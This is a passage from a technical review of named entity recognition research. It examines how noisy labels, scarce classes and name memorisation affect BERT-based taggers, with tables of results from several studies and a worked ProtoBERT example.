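| Source of the training labels | Label error | F1, real errors | F1, class-dependent simulation | F1, uniform simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL03 annotators | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
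| Crowd workers, correct label kept if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Matching against name lists and knowledge bases | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Hand-written rules, name lists and other taggers | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5, given one example | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

On average, real errors lowered the score by about 17 points more than uniform ones. Most of this gap comes from which classes the labels confuse, since the class-dependent simulation scored only 2.5 points above the real errors, and below them for the rule-based labels. BERT is robust to evenly spread errors because the right tag stays the most common one for each kind of name. But if a labelling method misses 60% of organisations, "no entity" becomes the most common label for an organisation, and a model that learns the main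 pattern learns to miss them. The errors in the labels from name lists and knowledge bases were mostly missed names, and a tagger fine-tuned on these labels found only 14% of the names in the miscellaneous class.

The two studies' error rates are not comparable. Merdjanovska and colleagues define label error as 100 minus the entity-level F1 of the labels, so one wrong tag makes the whole mention count as wrong. Measured by token, even the labels with 31.3% error had an F1 of 92.9. Tänzer and colleagues permuted up to half of the labels, which makes the small losses they measured more striking, but also shows how much the effect of wrong labels depends on the kind of error.

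Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained for 100 epochs and scored the model after each epoch against both the noisy and the corrected labels of its training sentences. With class-dependent errors, its predictions matched the corrected labels better early in training and fitted the noise only later, much as BERT's had done. With real errors from all six sources, its predictions matched the noisy labels better from the start. The same was true of a smaller model and of two sets of German labels. By the end, the models fitted every version of the labels almost perfectly.

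The team calls this immediate memorisation and attributes it to patterns in real errors. In one example, crowd workers tagged "Swiss" as a location and missed "Olympic", both understandable slips, while the simulation tagged "Grand Prix" as a location and missed "Zurich". A model can learn that annotators treat adjectives of nationality as places and then repeat the error in sentences it has never seen, which is not label memorisation in the strict sense. Agreement with noisy labels doesn't show how much of the error a model has learned as a rule and how much as single cases.

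The test scores suggest that models memorise wrong labels for particular names and also learn some errors as general rules. With more than 30% label error, the model also did worse on names that were absent from the training data, so it must have learned some errors as general rules. With the original annotators' labels and the better crowd labels, it did about as well on unseen names as on names with correct training labels, and did badly only on names that had been labelled wrongly, which looks like memorisation. It is also possible that annotators and models find the same names difficult, since even models trained on corrected labels missed some organisations. But only models trained on noisy labels often mistook organisations for locations, so that error does come from the training data.

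Given these results, the claim that BERT is robust to noise holds only for errors that are roughly random. Even the condition without added noise in the experiment by Tänzer and colleagues used the original CoNLL03 labels, which contain the annotators' errors. The validation labels come from the same annotation effort, so a model that learned the annotators' habits would have scored well on both sets of labels. On corrected test labels, training on the original annotations lowered XLM-RoBERTa's score by 4.2 points, while a similar amount of uniform noise lowered it by 0.2.

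Stopping at the right time also helps much less with real errors. Merdjanovska and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, which nobody could do in practice. This raised the F1 only from 77.2 to 77.8, averaged over the six noisy sets and the clean one. Training only on sentences without any errors raised it to 86.0, even though it meant discarding more than 60% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 had labelled. Those sentences are hard to find. Confident learning, which, like the loss-based detector, drops sentences whose labels have low probability under a model, scored 77.0, and the best of six published methods scored 78.4. A loss-based detector will miss any error to which the model has already learned to assign a high probability.

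### Labels written by language models

The labels from GPT-3.5 were the worst of the six sets, but developers now often use newer models to label training data for small taggers, which are cheaper to run. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) tested labels from two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. On the NoiseBench sentences, a tagger fine-tuned on such labels reached an F1 of 84.4, prompting the large model directly gave 83.5, and a tagger fine-tuned on clean labels reached 94.8. On OntoNotes, which has 18 classes, the corresponding scores were 65.5, 66.2 and 82.0. On all four datasets the small tagger scored within about three points of the model that had labelled its data. This suggests that the labelling errors were not random, because the tagger could have averaged out random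 errors and done much better than the large model.

The types of error also differed between datasets and prompts. For chemicals and diseases, most errors were omissions, while on the NoiseBench sentences one prompt led mostly to wrong classes and another mostly to invented names. The team therefore changed the loss to ignore a token if the tagger's prediction differs from its label and has low confidence, with a separate threshold for each type of error. For DistilBERT, the best version raised the average F1 on the NoiseBench sentences from 73.7 to 75.7. On the chemical and disease data, using one threshold for all differences lowered the score from 69.6 to 64.4, whereas ignoring only suspected omissions raised it to 70.7.

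*DynClean* (2025) describes another way to clean automatic NER labels, using how a model's predictions for each label change during training. In one example sentence, the method found that the labels left out "Orioles" and "Andy Etchebarren" and wrongly marked "Union".

### Where the wrong labels are stored

Feldman and Zhang's work on images suggested that a tagger stores names mostly in BERT's own layers, not in the small tagging layer. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, looked for the layers involved in memorisation when models classify text. They changed 15% of the labels in each of 12 tasks, such as judging the tone of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then fine-tuned BERT and three other 12-layer models for 50 epochs, by which point the models had memorised the changed labels.

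In the main test, the researchers took a model trained on some wrong labels and replaced some of its layers with the same layers from a model trained on correct labels. If the model then stopped giving the wrong labels but still handled the other examples, the replaced layers were probably needed for memorising. The researchers also reset layers to their pretrained state and retrained them on clean examples. To check the methods, they first built models in which training on the noisy task could change only two known layers. Replacing and retraining both identified these layers very reliably. Two other methods, one based on gradients and the other on classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors, ranked a correct layer first only about 60% of the time.

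Memorisation of the wrong labels was spread across layers. In most cases, changing one layer had less than 15% of the effect of changing all twelve. Dankers and Titov examined two tasks closely with one of the models, and had to change seven to ten layers to undo the memorisation completely. Early layers mattered more than late ones overall. As mislabelled examples passed through the network, their internal vectors started near those of the original class and gradually moved towards those of the new one. Replacing the lower six layers prevented this shift in every task, while replacing the upper six prevented it in only a few.

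Later layers contributed more to memorising in tasks where a model did better on new data (the rank correlations were at least 0.54 across all models). The addition models of Du and colleagues, which solved nearly all new sums, fit this pattern. The team read off a model's provisional answers to mislabelled sums layer by layer. The next-to-last layer gave the correct first digit in about half of the cases and the memorised one in about 10%. In the last layer, the memorised digit had replaced the correct one in almost every case. When the team put neuron activations from an earlier stage of training into the finished model, it gave far fewer of the memorised wrong answers, and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. The model was still computing the right answer and had learned small exceptions in addition, which may be why storing a few wrong labels does so little harm elsewhere.

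Neither study included NER. BERT tags ordinary news text well, so if the tendency Dankers and Titov found held for NER, later layers would play a large role. However, a tagger also has to store names, and it may not store them in the same way as a model stores a randomly changed sentence label. Dankers and Titov caution that real exceptions, such as sarcastic reviews, may behave differently from flipped labels. They also consider their methods better at ruling layers out than at proving a layer essential.

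### Larger models fine-tuned on wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) extends the experiments to models that generate text. It compares GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. Accuracy on the reviews was as follows:

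| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

All three models lost little with 20% of the labels flipped and much more with 40%. The reviews have only two classes, so with 40% flipped the correct label outnumbers the wrong one by only 60 to 40, a far smaller margin than in NER with evenly spread errors. Small differences in the table mean little, since Llama 2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none. In question answering, its F1 fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but only to 73.9 with 40%. The largest model held up best on the reviews at 40%, but not in question answering, so the results do not show that size protects against wrong labels. Typing errors in the input did almost no harm.

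The study also compares the internal vectors of models trained on clean and on noisy data. The vectors were similar in the early layers and generally differed more in the later ones, which hold more information about the task. The comparison uses test examples, so it shows where training on noise changed how a model represents new text. This is compatible with the findings of Dankers and Titov, who asked a different question: which layers a model needs to give a memorised label.

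Developers rarely update all the weights of a large model. A common alternative is LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that this correction has too few adjustable numbers to fit arbitrary labels. A rank-8 correction to a 768 by 768 matrix has 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 degrees of freedom, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. But Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares the two for GPT-2 on the reviews with 40% of labels flipped. The smaller number of trainable weights gave no protection in that case, as LoRA reached 73.9% and full fine-tuning 75.5%.

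## Training on very few examples of a class

The second half of the study by Tänzer and colleagues makes one class of name rare in the training data to test how well a tagger learns from a few correct examples. Ignoring unusual examples works best when some labels are wrong, but here the tagger has to learn as much as possible from them.

### Deleting most of a class

The team deleted all but a set number of the CoNLL03 training sentences that contained a location. They then fine-tuned BERT on the remaining data and scored it on locations alone. They did the same with the miscellaneous class, and with DNA and proteins in JNLPBA. Deleting whole sentences rather than only their tags avoided teaching BERT that place names are non-entities, but it also removed the other names in those sentences. In a similar experiment in *Template-Based Named Entity Recognition Using BART*, Cui, Wu and colleagues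 (2021) cut two of the four CoNLL03 classes to 50 mentions each, which left 3,806 of about 14,000 training sentences.

On CoNLL03, BERT needed at least 25 sentences with the scarce class before it began to predict that class on the validation data. The score then rose quickly and levelled off at about 100 sentences. On JNLPBA, the minimum was almost 50, and the score levelled off later. These figures count sentences, which Tänzer and colleagues call examples, and one sentence may contain several mentions of the class.

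In runs with between 5 and 95 location sentences, BERT's F1 on the training locations stayed about equally high, but its F1 on the validation locations fell steeply as the number of sentences decreased. BERT had therefore fitted its few examples by learning something particular to those sentences or names, and had learned little about what places have in common.

When there were fewer location examples, BERT also tended to first label them correctly in earlier epochs. In the experiments with noise, it learned the wrong labels last. So although BERT failed to generalise from a scarce class, it does not seem to have treated its examples as noise.

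### How ProtoBERT works

To improve on these results, the team built ProtoBERT, which combines BERT with a prototypical network. In an ordinary classification layer, the weights for each tag start at random values and have to be learned from examples of that tag. A prototypical network, a method first developed for images, instead represents each class by the average of its examples' vectors and assigns a new item to the class with the nearest average. *Few-shot classification in Named Entity Recognition Task* (Fritzler, Logacheva and Kretov, 2018) applied the method to names, using an older type of network than BERT. The method did better than a standard tagger when a class had about 20 labelled mentions, but failed when the class had none in training.

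At each training step, the procedure draws two sets of labelled tokens from the training data. It computes the averages from the *support set* and then classifies the tokens in the *query set*. Let *f*(*x*) be the vector that BERT and one added linear layer compute for a token *x*, and let *S*ₖ be the support tokens of class *k*. The average, or centroid, of the class is

*c*ₖ = (1 / |*S*ₖ|) × Σ *f*(*x*) over all *x* in *S*ₖ

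The probability that a query token *x* belongs to class *k* is a softmax over negative distances, so that a nearer centroid gives a higher probability:

*p*(*k* | *x*) = exp(−*d*(*f*(*x*), *c*ₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−*d*(*f*(*x*), *c*ⱼ))

Here *d* is the straight-line distance. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the query tokens, which moves tokens of the same class closer together.

ProtoBERT learns a single number, *d*_O, and uses it as every token's distance to the non-entity tag O. It tags a token as O if no centroid is closer than *d*_O. O has no centroid of its own because verbs, commas and football scores have no common meaning for an average to represent. *Simple and Effective Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition with Structured Nearest Neighbor Learning* (2020) points out this problem in earlier prototype taggers. Fritzler and colleagues had used a learned number for O in the same way.

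Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers and that *d*_O is 2. The support set contains three locations, "Baghdad" at (5, 2), "Kabul" at (4, 3) and "Atlanta" at (3, 1), and two persons, "Ekeus" at (−1, 6) and "Kenneth" at (1, 6). The location centroid is (4, 2) and the person centroid is (0, 6). The query token "Kuwait" is at (3, 2), which is 1 away from the location centroid and 5 away from the person centroid.

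| Class | Distance from "Kuwait" | exp(−distance) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 0.368 | 0.72 |
| O | 2 (learned) | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| Person | 5 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

The model tags "Kuwait" as a location. A token such as "heads" at (0, −1) is 5 away from the location centroid and 7 from the person centroid, so the model tags it O, with a probability of 0.95. If "Baghdad" were the only location in the support set, the location centroid would be at (5, 2), which is 2 away from "Kuwait", and the model would give "Kuwait" a probability of 0.49 for both location and O. A single example can define a class, but the result depends heavily on which example it is.

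ProtoBERT also changes how often a rare class appears in training. It draws a fixed number of support tokens from each rare class and another fixed number from each of the other classes, and it sets the proportions in the query set in a similar way. It can therefore reuse the same few location sentences many times. If a class is missing from a support set, ProtoBERT sets that class's distance to 400, which makes its probability practically zero for that step.

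To tag new text, the team computed the centroids in two ways. The more accurate method used all the training examples. The other kept a running average of the centroids from the training steps, which cut training time on CoNLL03 to a third and lowered F1 by at most about 0.4 points.

### ProtoBERT's results

With 15 location sentences, ProtoBERT's F1 on locations was 40 points higher than BERT's. The advantage shrank as the number of sentences grew, and on the full datasets the two models were close:

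| Dataset | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | BERT | 88.97 | 89.75 | 89.35 |
| CoNLL03 | ProtoBERT | 89.26 | 90.49 | 89.87 |
| JNLPBA | BERT | 72.99 | 77.90 | 75.36 |
| JNLPBA | ProtoBERT | 68.66 | 80.03 | 73.91 |

ProtoBERT did at least as well as BERT on CoNLL03 and WNUT17, gaining about 4.5 points on WNUT17, but scored 1.5 points lower on JNLPBA. The JNLPBA result contradicts Tänzer and colleagues' statement that ProtoBERT does at least as well as BERT on all tasks. On that dataset, ProtoBERT found more of the true names but also proposed many more false ones, so it probably tagged tokens as names too readily.

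The 40-point gain could come from the centroids, from the more frequent sampling of rare classes, or from both. The team did not test an ordinary classification layer with the same sampling, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

In *Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) compared a classification layer with prototypes, fine-tuning RoBERTa on five sentences for each class so that no class was much rarer than the others. On CoNLL03 the prototypes reached an F1 of 58.4 and the classification layer 53.5. The classification layer was slightly ahead on average over ten datasets (50.2 against 48.8) and on the full CoNLL03 data (91.9 against 91.1). Prototypes added only about 5 points on CoNLL03 when the classes were balanced, so much of ProtoBERT's gain probably came from correcting the imbalance. This evidence is indirect and the comparison is rough,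 since the two studies used different models and sampled their examples differently.

Huang and colleagues also found a weakness in representing each class by a single point, or prototype. When they used prototypes for new classes without further training, F1 on restaurant reviews stayed at 33 as they increased the examples from 10 to 500 per class. F1 rose from 34.5 to 38.6 over the same range when they gave each class several centroids, one for every five examples. The miscellaneous class in CoNLL03 may also be poorly represented by a single point, because it contains both nationalities and sports events.

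### Whether BERT needs a minimum number of examples

Tänzer and colleagues conclude from the experiments on scarce classes that BERT "is not able to learn from individual examples". Taken literally, this conflicts with their training curves, in which BERT fitted even five sentences. The curves better support the weaker claim that BERT does not generalise to new mentions of a class until it has seen about 25 sentences. Experiments with other training sets show that this number varies.

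In *Template-free Prompt Tuning for Few-shot NER*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used CoNLL03 and an 11-class version of OntoNotes. They drew small training sets with exactly the same number of mentions of every class, then fine-tuned an ordinary BERT tagger four times on each of three sets and averaged the results.

| Mentions of each class | F1 of BERT, CoNLL03 | F1 of BERT, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
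| 5 | 41.9 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 68.7 | 60.2 |
| 50 | 73.2 | 68.4 |

In the first row, BERT scored 41.9, whereas a tagger that never predicted a class with fewer than 25 examples would score zero. The standard deviation was 12 points, so the result depended a good deal on the particular examples and training run.

### The pull of the non-entity tag

The difference is most likely due to class balance. In the sets used by Ma and colleagues, locations are as common as any other class, and the non-entity tokens come from only a few sentences. Tänzer and colleagues mix a few location sentences with thousands of others. *Majority or Minority* (2024) notes that taggers mistake names for non-entities because the O (non-entity) label dominates NER data.

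The loss function is partly the cause. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) explains that under cross-entropy, every example of one class is also a negative example for all the others, so a rare class receives mostly gradients that lower its score. If a tagger gives the location tag a probability *p*, the derivative of the loss with respect to that tag's score is *p* − 1 on a location token and *p* on any other token. Suppose that 5 of 100,000 training tokens are locations, and that the new layer starts by giving each of the nine tags a probability of 1/9. The five location tokens together push the score up by 5 × 8/9 ≈ 4.4, while the other tokens push it down by 99,995 × 1/9 ≈ 11,111. If the layer has a bias term for each tag, these effects cancel only when the average probability of the location tag equals its share of the data, which is 1 in 20,000.

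BERT can still fit the five training tokens by using features that only they have. But a new place name will get the location tag only if its vector provides enough evidence to overcome that very low average. In a balanced set with 5 locations among 200 tokens, the average would be 1 in 40, and much weaker evidence would be enough. This would explain why training scores stayed high while validation scores collapsed, and why the minimum number of sentences varies with the rest of the data.

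A standard remedy for class imbalance is to weight the loss on each class by the inverse of its frequency. Fine-tuning BERT this way on 15 location sentences would show how much of the problem comes from imbalance.

### Training settings and the baseline

Poor training settings could also have made BERT look worse than it is. Tänzer and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, above the range of 0.00002 to 0.00005 that Devlin and colleagues had proposed. Fine-tuning on small datasets is also known to be unstable. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 48% of the runs on one small sentence-pair task ended with an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing, when the optimiser lacked a correction that reduces the size of the first updates. On another task with 1,000 examples, training for longer raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5%.

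Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced failed fine-tuning runs to vanishing gradients, which leave the lower layers almost unchanged. Many more runs failed when they cut the training data to 1,000 examples, but almost none did when they also trained for as many steps as on the full data. The smaller datasets still led to lower accuracy on new examples.

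This kind of failure differs from what happened with the scarce classes. Mosbach and colleagues' failed runs never fitted their training data, while BERT fitted the location sentences well. The failures also occurred in larger models, and they saw no instability in BERT-base, the size that Tänzer and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate of 0.0001 with five sentences per class and still reached 53.5 on CoNLL03. A lower learning rate might change the minimum somewhat but probably would not remove it.

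BERT's score on the full CoNLL03 data, 89.35, is also lower than some published scores, but it is not evidence of faulty training, because it lies between two other figures for BERT-base. *Label-Guided In-Context Learning for Named Entity Recognition* (Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives 90.4 on a sample of 1,000 test sentences, and *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives 87.92. Among the higher scores, Cui and colleagues report 91.73 for a BERT tagger. *Exploring Cross-sentence Contexts for Named Entity Recognition with BERT* (Luoma and Pyysalo, 2020) uses the larger version of BERT and reports 91.70 for single sentences and 93.44 when the model also reads the sentences that follow.

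### Using the meaning of a class

An ordinary classification layer treats each tag as a number between one and nine and does not use the class's name, such as "location". Methods that use words for the classes can draw on what the model learned in pretraining, and they need fewer examples.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict a typical name of the right class in place of each name, such as "John" in place of "Obama". The method keeps BERT's original output layer and adds no weights. With five mentions of each class, it raised F1 on CoNLL03 from 41.9 to 49.6, but with 50 mentions the gain was only half a point. The method uses extra information, since the team chose the typical names with the help of Wikidata lists.

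Cui and colleagues used BART, a model that generates text, to compare statements such as "Bangkok is a location entity" and "Bangkok is not a named entity" for every possible span of up to eight words. In their experiment with 50 mentions each of two classes and thousands of mentions of the others, BART's F1 on the two scarce classes was 11 and 13 points higher than that of a BERT tagger. (The paper first names persons and locations as the scarce classes, but then gives the gains for locations and the miscellaneous class.) These training data were also heavily unbalanced, so using the meaning of the class seems to reduce the harm from imbalance. However, the results depend heavily on how the statements are worded. On the full data, BART reached a validation F1 of 95.27 with the best template, but only 76.80 with one that used the phrase "should be tagged as".

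Large language models can do the task from a prompt, without changing their weights. Zhang, Lan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the names of the four CoNLL03 classes and a varying number of labelled sentences drawn at random from the training data.

| Labelled sentences in the prompt | F1 of GPT-4o on CoNLL03 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 76.3 |
| 25 | 84.3 |
| 100 | 87.4 |
| 500 | 88.8 |

With 100 sentences, GPT-4o came within about half a point of BERT-base fine-tuned on all 14,041. GPT-4o needs no minimum number of examples here because it already has a usable concept of a location. The examples probably teach it mainly the dataset's conventions, such as tagging nationalities as miscellaneous. These tests date from early 2025, and newer models may need fewer examples. CoNLL03 has been public since 2003, so some of its sentences may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data.

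Bai and colleagues reached 93.6 on CoNLL03 with GPT-4o and only eight examples in each prompt. However, their method chose the eight most useful examples for each test sentence from the whole training set and also used statistics from all of its labels, so this was not a test with scarce labels. They ran such a test on a collection of disease names. F1 was 75.7, 76.0 and 78.1 with 16, 64 and 256 labelled examples in total, compared with 84.8 when the method could use the full training set of about 5,400 sentences. Sixteen examples were therefore enough for most of the full-data score, and adding more raised it slowly.

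A large model can also produce the examples that a small tagger lacks. Zhang, Lan and colleagues used 100 hand-labelled sentences in each of five subject areas, such as music and politics, to prompt DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to label 2,000 more. BERT fine-tuned on the new labels reached an average F1 of 83.0, or 84.8 after extra steps to correct the labels. Prompting DeepSeek-V3 directly with the same hand-labelled sentences gave 79.4, or 81.9 with the correction steps. BERT may have done better than the model that labelled its data because it averaged out some of that model's errors.

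### Few sentences also mean few names

The figures of 25 and 100 sentences apply to rare classes, not to rare names in a common class such as persons. They cannot be used to estimate how many times BERT would need to see "Ekeus" to remember it.

Within the scarce class itself, however, the effect of having few examples of the class is hard to separate from the effect of unseen names. Deleting nearly all location sentences removes nearly all place names from the training data. A tagger trained on five location sentences gets only a handful of places labelled as locations, so most places in the validation data are new to it. With 100 sentences, it is trained on more names, probably including some of the most frequent ones, so part of the improvement between 25 and 100 sentences may come from memorising names rather than learning the class better.

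To separate the two effects, one could fine-tune one tagger on 50 sentences about 50 different places and another on 50 sentences about just five, so that both have the same number of examples of the class. If the first tagger did better on places that neither had seen, that would show that the variety of names matters for learning the class. Scoring the five repeated places separately would show how much the second tagger gained from memorising them.

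## Scoring seen and unseen names separately

The experiments with scarce classes could not fully separate a lack of examples from a lack of names. A simpler comparison leaves the training data unchanged. After fine-tuning a tagger, a researcher sorts the test mentions by whether their surface form occurs as a name in the training data, then scores the two groups separately. A tagger that depends heavily on stored names should do much worse on the unseen names.

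### How the share of unseen names changes a score

Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall on each group, where *u* is the share of test mentions that are unseen:

recall = (1 − *u*) × recall on seen mentions + *u* × recall on unseen mentions

The table applies this to two imaginary taggers and two test sets.

| | Recall on seen | Recall on unseen | Overall, 35% unseen | Overall, 93% unseen |
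|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger A | 95% | 60% | 82.75% | 62.45% |
| Tagger B | 90% | 70% | 83.00% | 71.40% |

Tagger A's score falls by 20 points from the first test set to the second. The two taggers score almost the same on the first, but B is 9 points ahead on the second. A single score on a test set full of familiar names can therefore hide a large difference in how well taggers handle new ones.

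Precision is harder to split between seen and unseen names. If a tagger marks an ordinary word as a name, the mistake belongs to neither group, because there is no true mention to classify. Several of the studies below therefore report only recall for each group.

### Three older taggers on seven collections

Augenstein and colleagues made the comparison in 2017 with three taggers that predate BERT. CRFSuite and Stanford NER predict the most probable sequence of tags from hand-designed features, such as a word's capitalisation, its first and last letters and the words around it. SENNA is a neural network that starts from word vectors learned on unlabelled text. The team trained and tested the taggers on seven English collections with 19 test sets in total, including newswire, telephone conversations and tweets. They kept only persons, locations and organisations, and counted a name as seen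 if the same string had occurred as a name of any class in training.

The share of unseen mentions ranged from 35.1% in the CoNLL03 development set to 93.1% in UMBC, a small collection of tweets. The table gives some results for Stanford NER. Its last column gives the F1 of the team's memorisation baseline, which uses the longer match when two stored strings overlap.

| Test set | Training mentions | Unseen share | F1 on seen | F1 on unseen | F1 of the baseline |
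|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03, development | 20,061 | 35.1% | 97.6 | 84.7 | 45.1 |
| CoNLL03, test | 20,061 | 49.6% | 95.1 | 82.7 | 32.3 |
| ACE, newswire | 2,624 | 45.3% | 80.8 | 34.9 | 38.2 |
| MUC 7, newswire | 552 | 72.0% | 95.1 | 46.5 | 27.3 |
| ACE, weblogs | 954 | 85.3% | 86.1 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| UMBC, tweets | 321 | 93.1% | 70.0 | 21.1 | 9.9 |

Averaged over the test sets, F1 was lower on unseen names than on seen ones by 21.77 points for SENNA, 29.41 for CRFSuite and 35.68 for Stanford NER. Most of the loss was in recall. CRFSuite's precision fell from 89.6% to 74.4%, but its recall fell from 67.2% to 37.3%, so it missed new names more often than it mislabelled them. The scores for seen and unseen names don't count ordinary words wrongly tagged as names, so they are not comparable with an overall F1.

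The averages are only rough. Elsewhere the same paper gives two different figures for the average difference across all three taggers, about 17 points and about 23. Its table also contains evident misprints for SENNA on OntoNotes and on one set of tweets, where the figures for unseen names repeat Stanford NER's figures for seen ones. Despite these errors, the pattern is clear in the rows for the other two taggers.

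SENNA had the smallest gap, probably because its word vectors place an unfamiliar name near familiar names that occur in similar text. On the CoNLL03 test set, it scored 93.0 on seen names and 89.5 on unseen ones. However, its unlabelled training text included the Reuters collection from which the CoNLL03 stories come, so that text very probably contained many of the "unseen" names.

### How much the memorisation baseline explains

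Augenstein and colleagues noticed that the taggers tended to do well where the baseline did well. They concluded that memorisation, or something like it, accounts for much of NER systems' performance.

The figures in their table support a weaker claim. Across the 19 test sets, the correlation between the baseline's F1 and Stanford NER's is 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 they report for tag density, the share of tokens that belong to names, which is unrelated to overlap between training and test data. There are also large exceptions. The baseline scored lower on tweets from a 2013 competition than on ACE newswire (11.4 against 38.2), but Stanford NER scored higher on the tweets (70.3 against 51.5).

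Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause. News agencies write about the same countries and politicians every day, so their text repeats many names. Their editors also enforce a regular style with consistent capital letters, which makes new names easier to recognise. A tagger that stored no names would therefore tend to score higher on texts where the baseline scores higher.

The weighted average shows how much of the difference in recall between two test sets comes from their shares of unseen names. Stanford NER found 97.3% of the seen and 81.8% of the unseen mentions in the CoNLL03 development set, or 91.9% overall. In UMBC it found 53.9% and 12.5%, or 15.3% overall. With UMBC's share of unseen names but CoNLL03's recall on each group, overall recall would have been 82.9%. The difference in shares therefore explains 9 of the 77 points between the two sets, or 24 if the calculation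 instead uses CoNLL03's share and UMBC's recall on each group.

Most of the difference comes from lower recall within each group, and the amount of training data is one reason. When Augenstein and colleagues cut every training set to the size of UMBC's, Stanford NER's F1 on the CoNLL03 development set fell from 92.2 to 57.1, which is still more than twice its score on UMBC.

A tagger also cannot find an unseen name by recalling the whole string from memory. On the CoNLL03 test set, about 45% of the mentions that Stanford NER found were unseen, although it may have recognised parts of some of them, such as a surname.

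The baseline, however, seems to understate what memorisation can do. Its recall on the CoNLL03 test set was only 23%, although half of the mentions had occurred in training. The CoNLL task organisers' list reached 51% on the same test set with four classes. Ambiguous names alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

In another experiment, Augenstein and colleagues trained the taggers on OntoNotes newswire and tested them on the other collections. The average F1 was 56.1 on seen names and 47.7 on unseen ones, a much smaller gap than before. On the CoNLL03 test set, the taggers scored higher on unseen names (59.5) than on seen ones (54.9). The team suggests that CoNLL03's regular contexts helped, since many of its texts are cricket reports in which players' names appear in the same positions. The two collections also follow different annotation rules, so a label learned from one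 may be wrong in the other.

### Names seen with a different label

A seen name can mislead a tagger if its label in the test sentence differs from its label in training. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, therefore replaced the two groups with a scale. Their entity coverage ratio measures how well a name's training labels match its test labels:

ρ = Σₖ (share of the name's training mentions with label *k*) × (share of its test mentions with label *k*)

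If "Chelsea" has six person labels and four organisation labels in the training data, and three person labels and two organisation labels in the test data, its ratio is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A name that always has the same label in both gets 1. A name gets 0 if it is absent from the training data or has only labels there that it doesn't have in the test data. Fu and colleagues score these two cases separately.

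They trained taggers with the same overall design, a bi-LSTM-type network, but different word vectors at the start. GloVe is a set of fixed vectors learned from web text, with one vector per word whatever the sentence, and Flair is a language model that reads text letter by letter. The F1 scores on CoNLL03 were as follows:

| Starting vectors | Always the same label in training | Same label more than half the time | Same label half the time or less | Only other labels | Not in training |
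|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.1 | 94.8 | 73.5 | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| GloVe | 98.4 | 96.3 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 87.2 |
| BERT | 97.7 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 92.4 |
| Flair and GloVe | 98.6 | 96.4 | 87.1 | 73.6 | 93.4 |

The last two columns are good evidence of name memorisation. The tagger with random vectors scored 28 points lower on names it had seen only with other labels than on names it had never seen. With BERT's vectors, the difference was 15 points. A conflicting label in training would do little harm if a tagger used only the sentence and the form of the word.

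Part of that difference has other causes. A name that changes class between training and test is ambiguous, so it would be hard even for a tagger that had memorised nothing. Annotators' mistakes also end up in this column, because a wrong label in the test data looks like a change of class. Fu and colleagues used the ratio to find such mistakes and corrected 65 sentences in the test set and 14 in the training set, which raised the overall F1 with BERT's vectors from 91.34 to 92.16. The pattern was less consistent on WNUT16, an earlier set of tweets. BERT's vectors gave 34.7 on names that had only other labels in training and 41.9 on new names, but ELMo, another language model, gave 44.2 and 43.3.

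*TMR* ("Tough Mentions Recall"; Tu and Lignos, 2021) makes a similar distinction, using a fine-tuned BERT and the corrected CoNLL03 data. It divides unseen mentions into two kinds. A mention has *unseen tokens* if its string never occurs as a name in training, and an *unseen type* if the string occurs there as a name but never with the same class, as when "Newcastle" is a city in the training data and a football club in the test data.

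| Data | Unseen tokens, share of mentions | Unseen type, share of mentions | BERT's recall, all mentions | BERT's recall, unseen tokens | BERT's recall, unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, CoNLL03 | 46.1% | 1.5% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Spanish, CoNLL-2002 | 37.8% | 1.8% | 88.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

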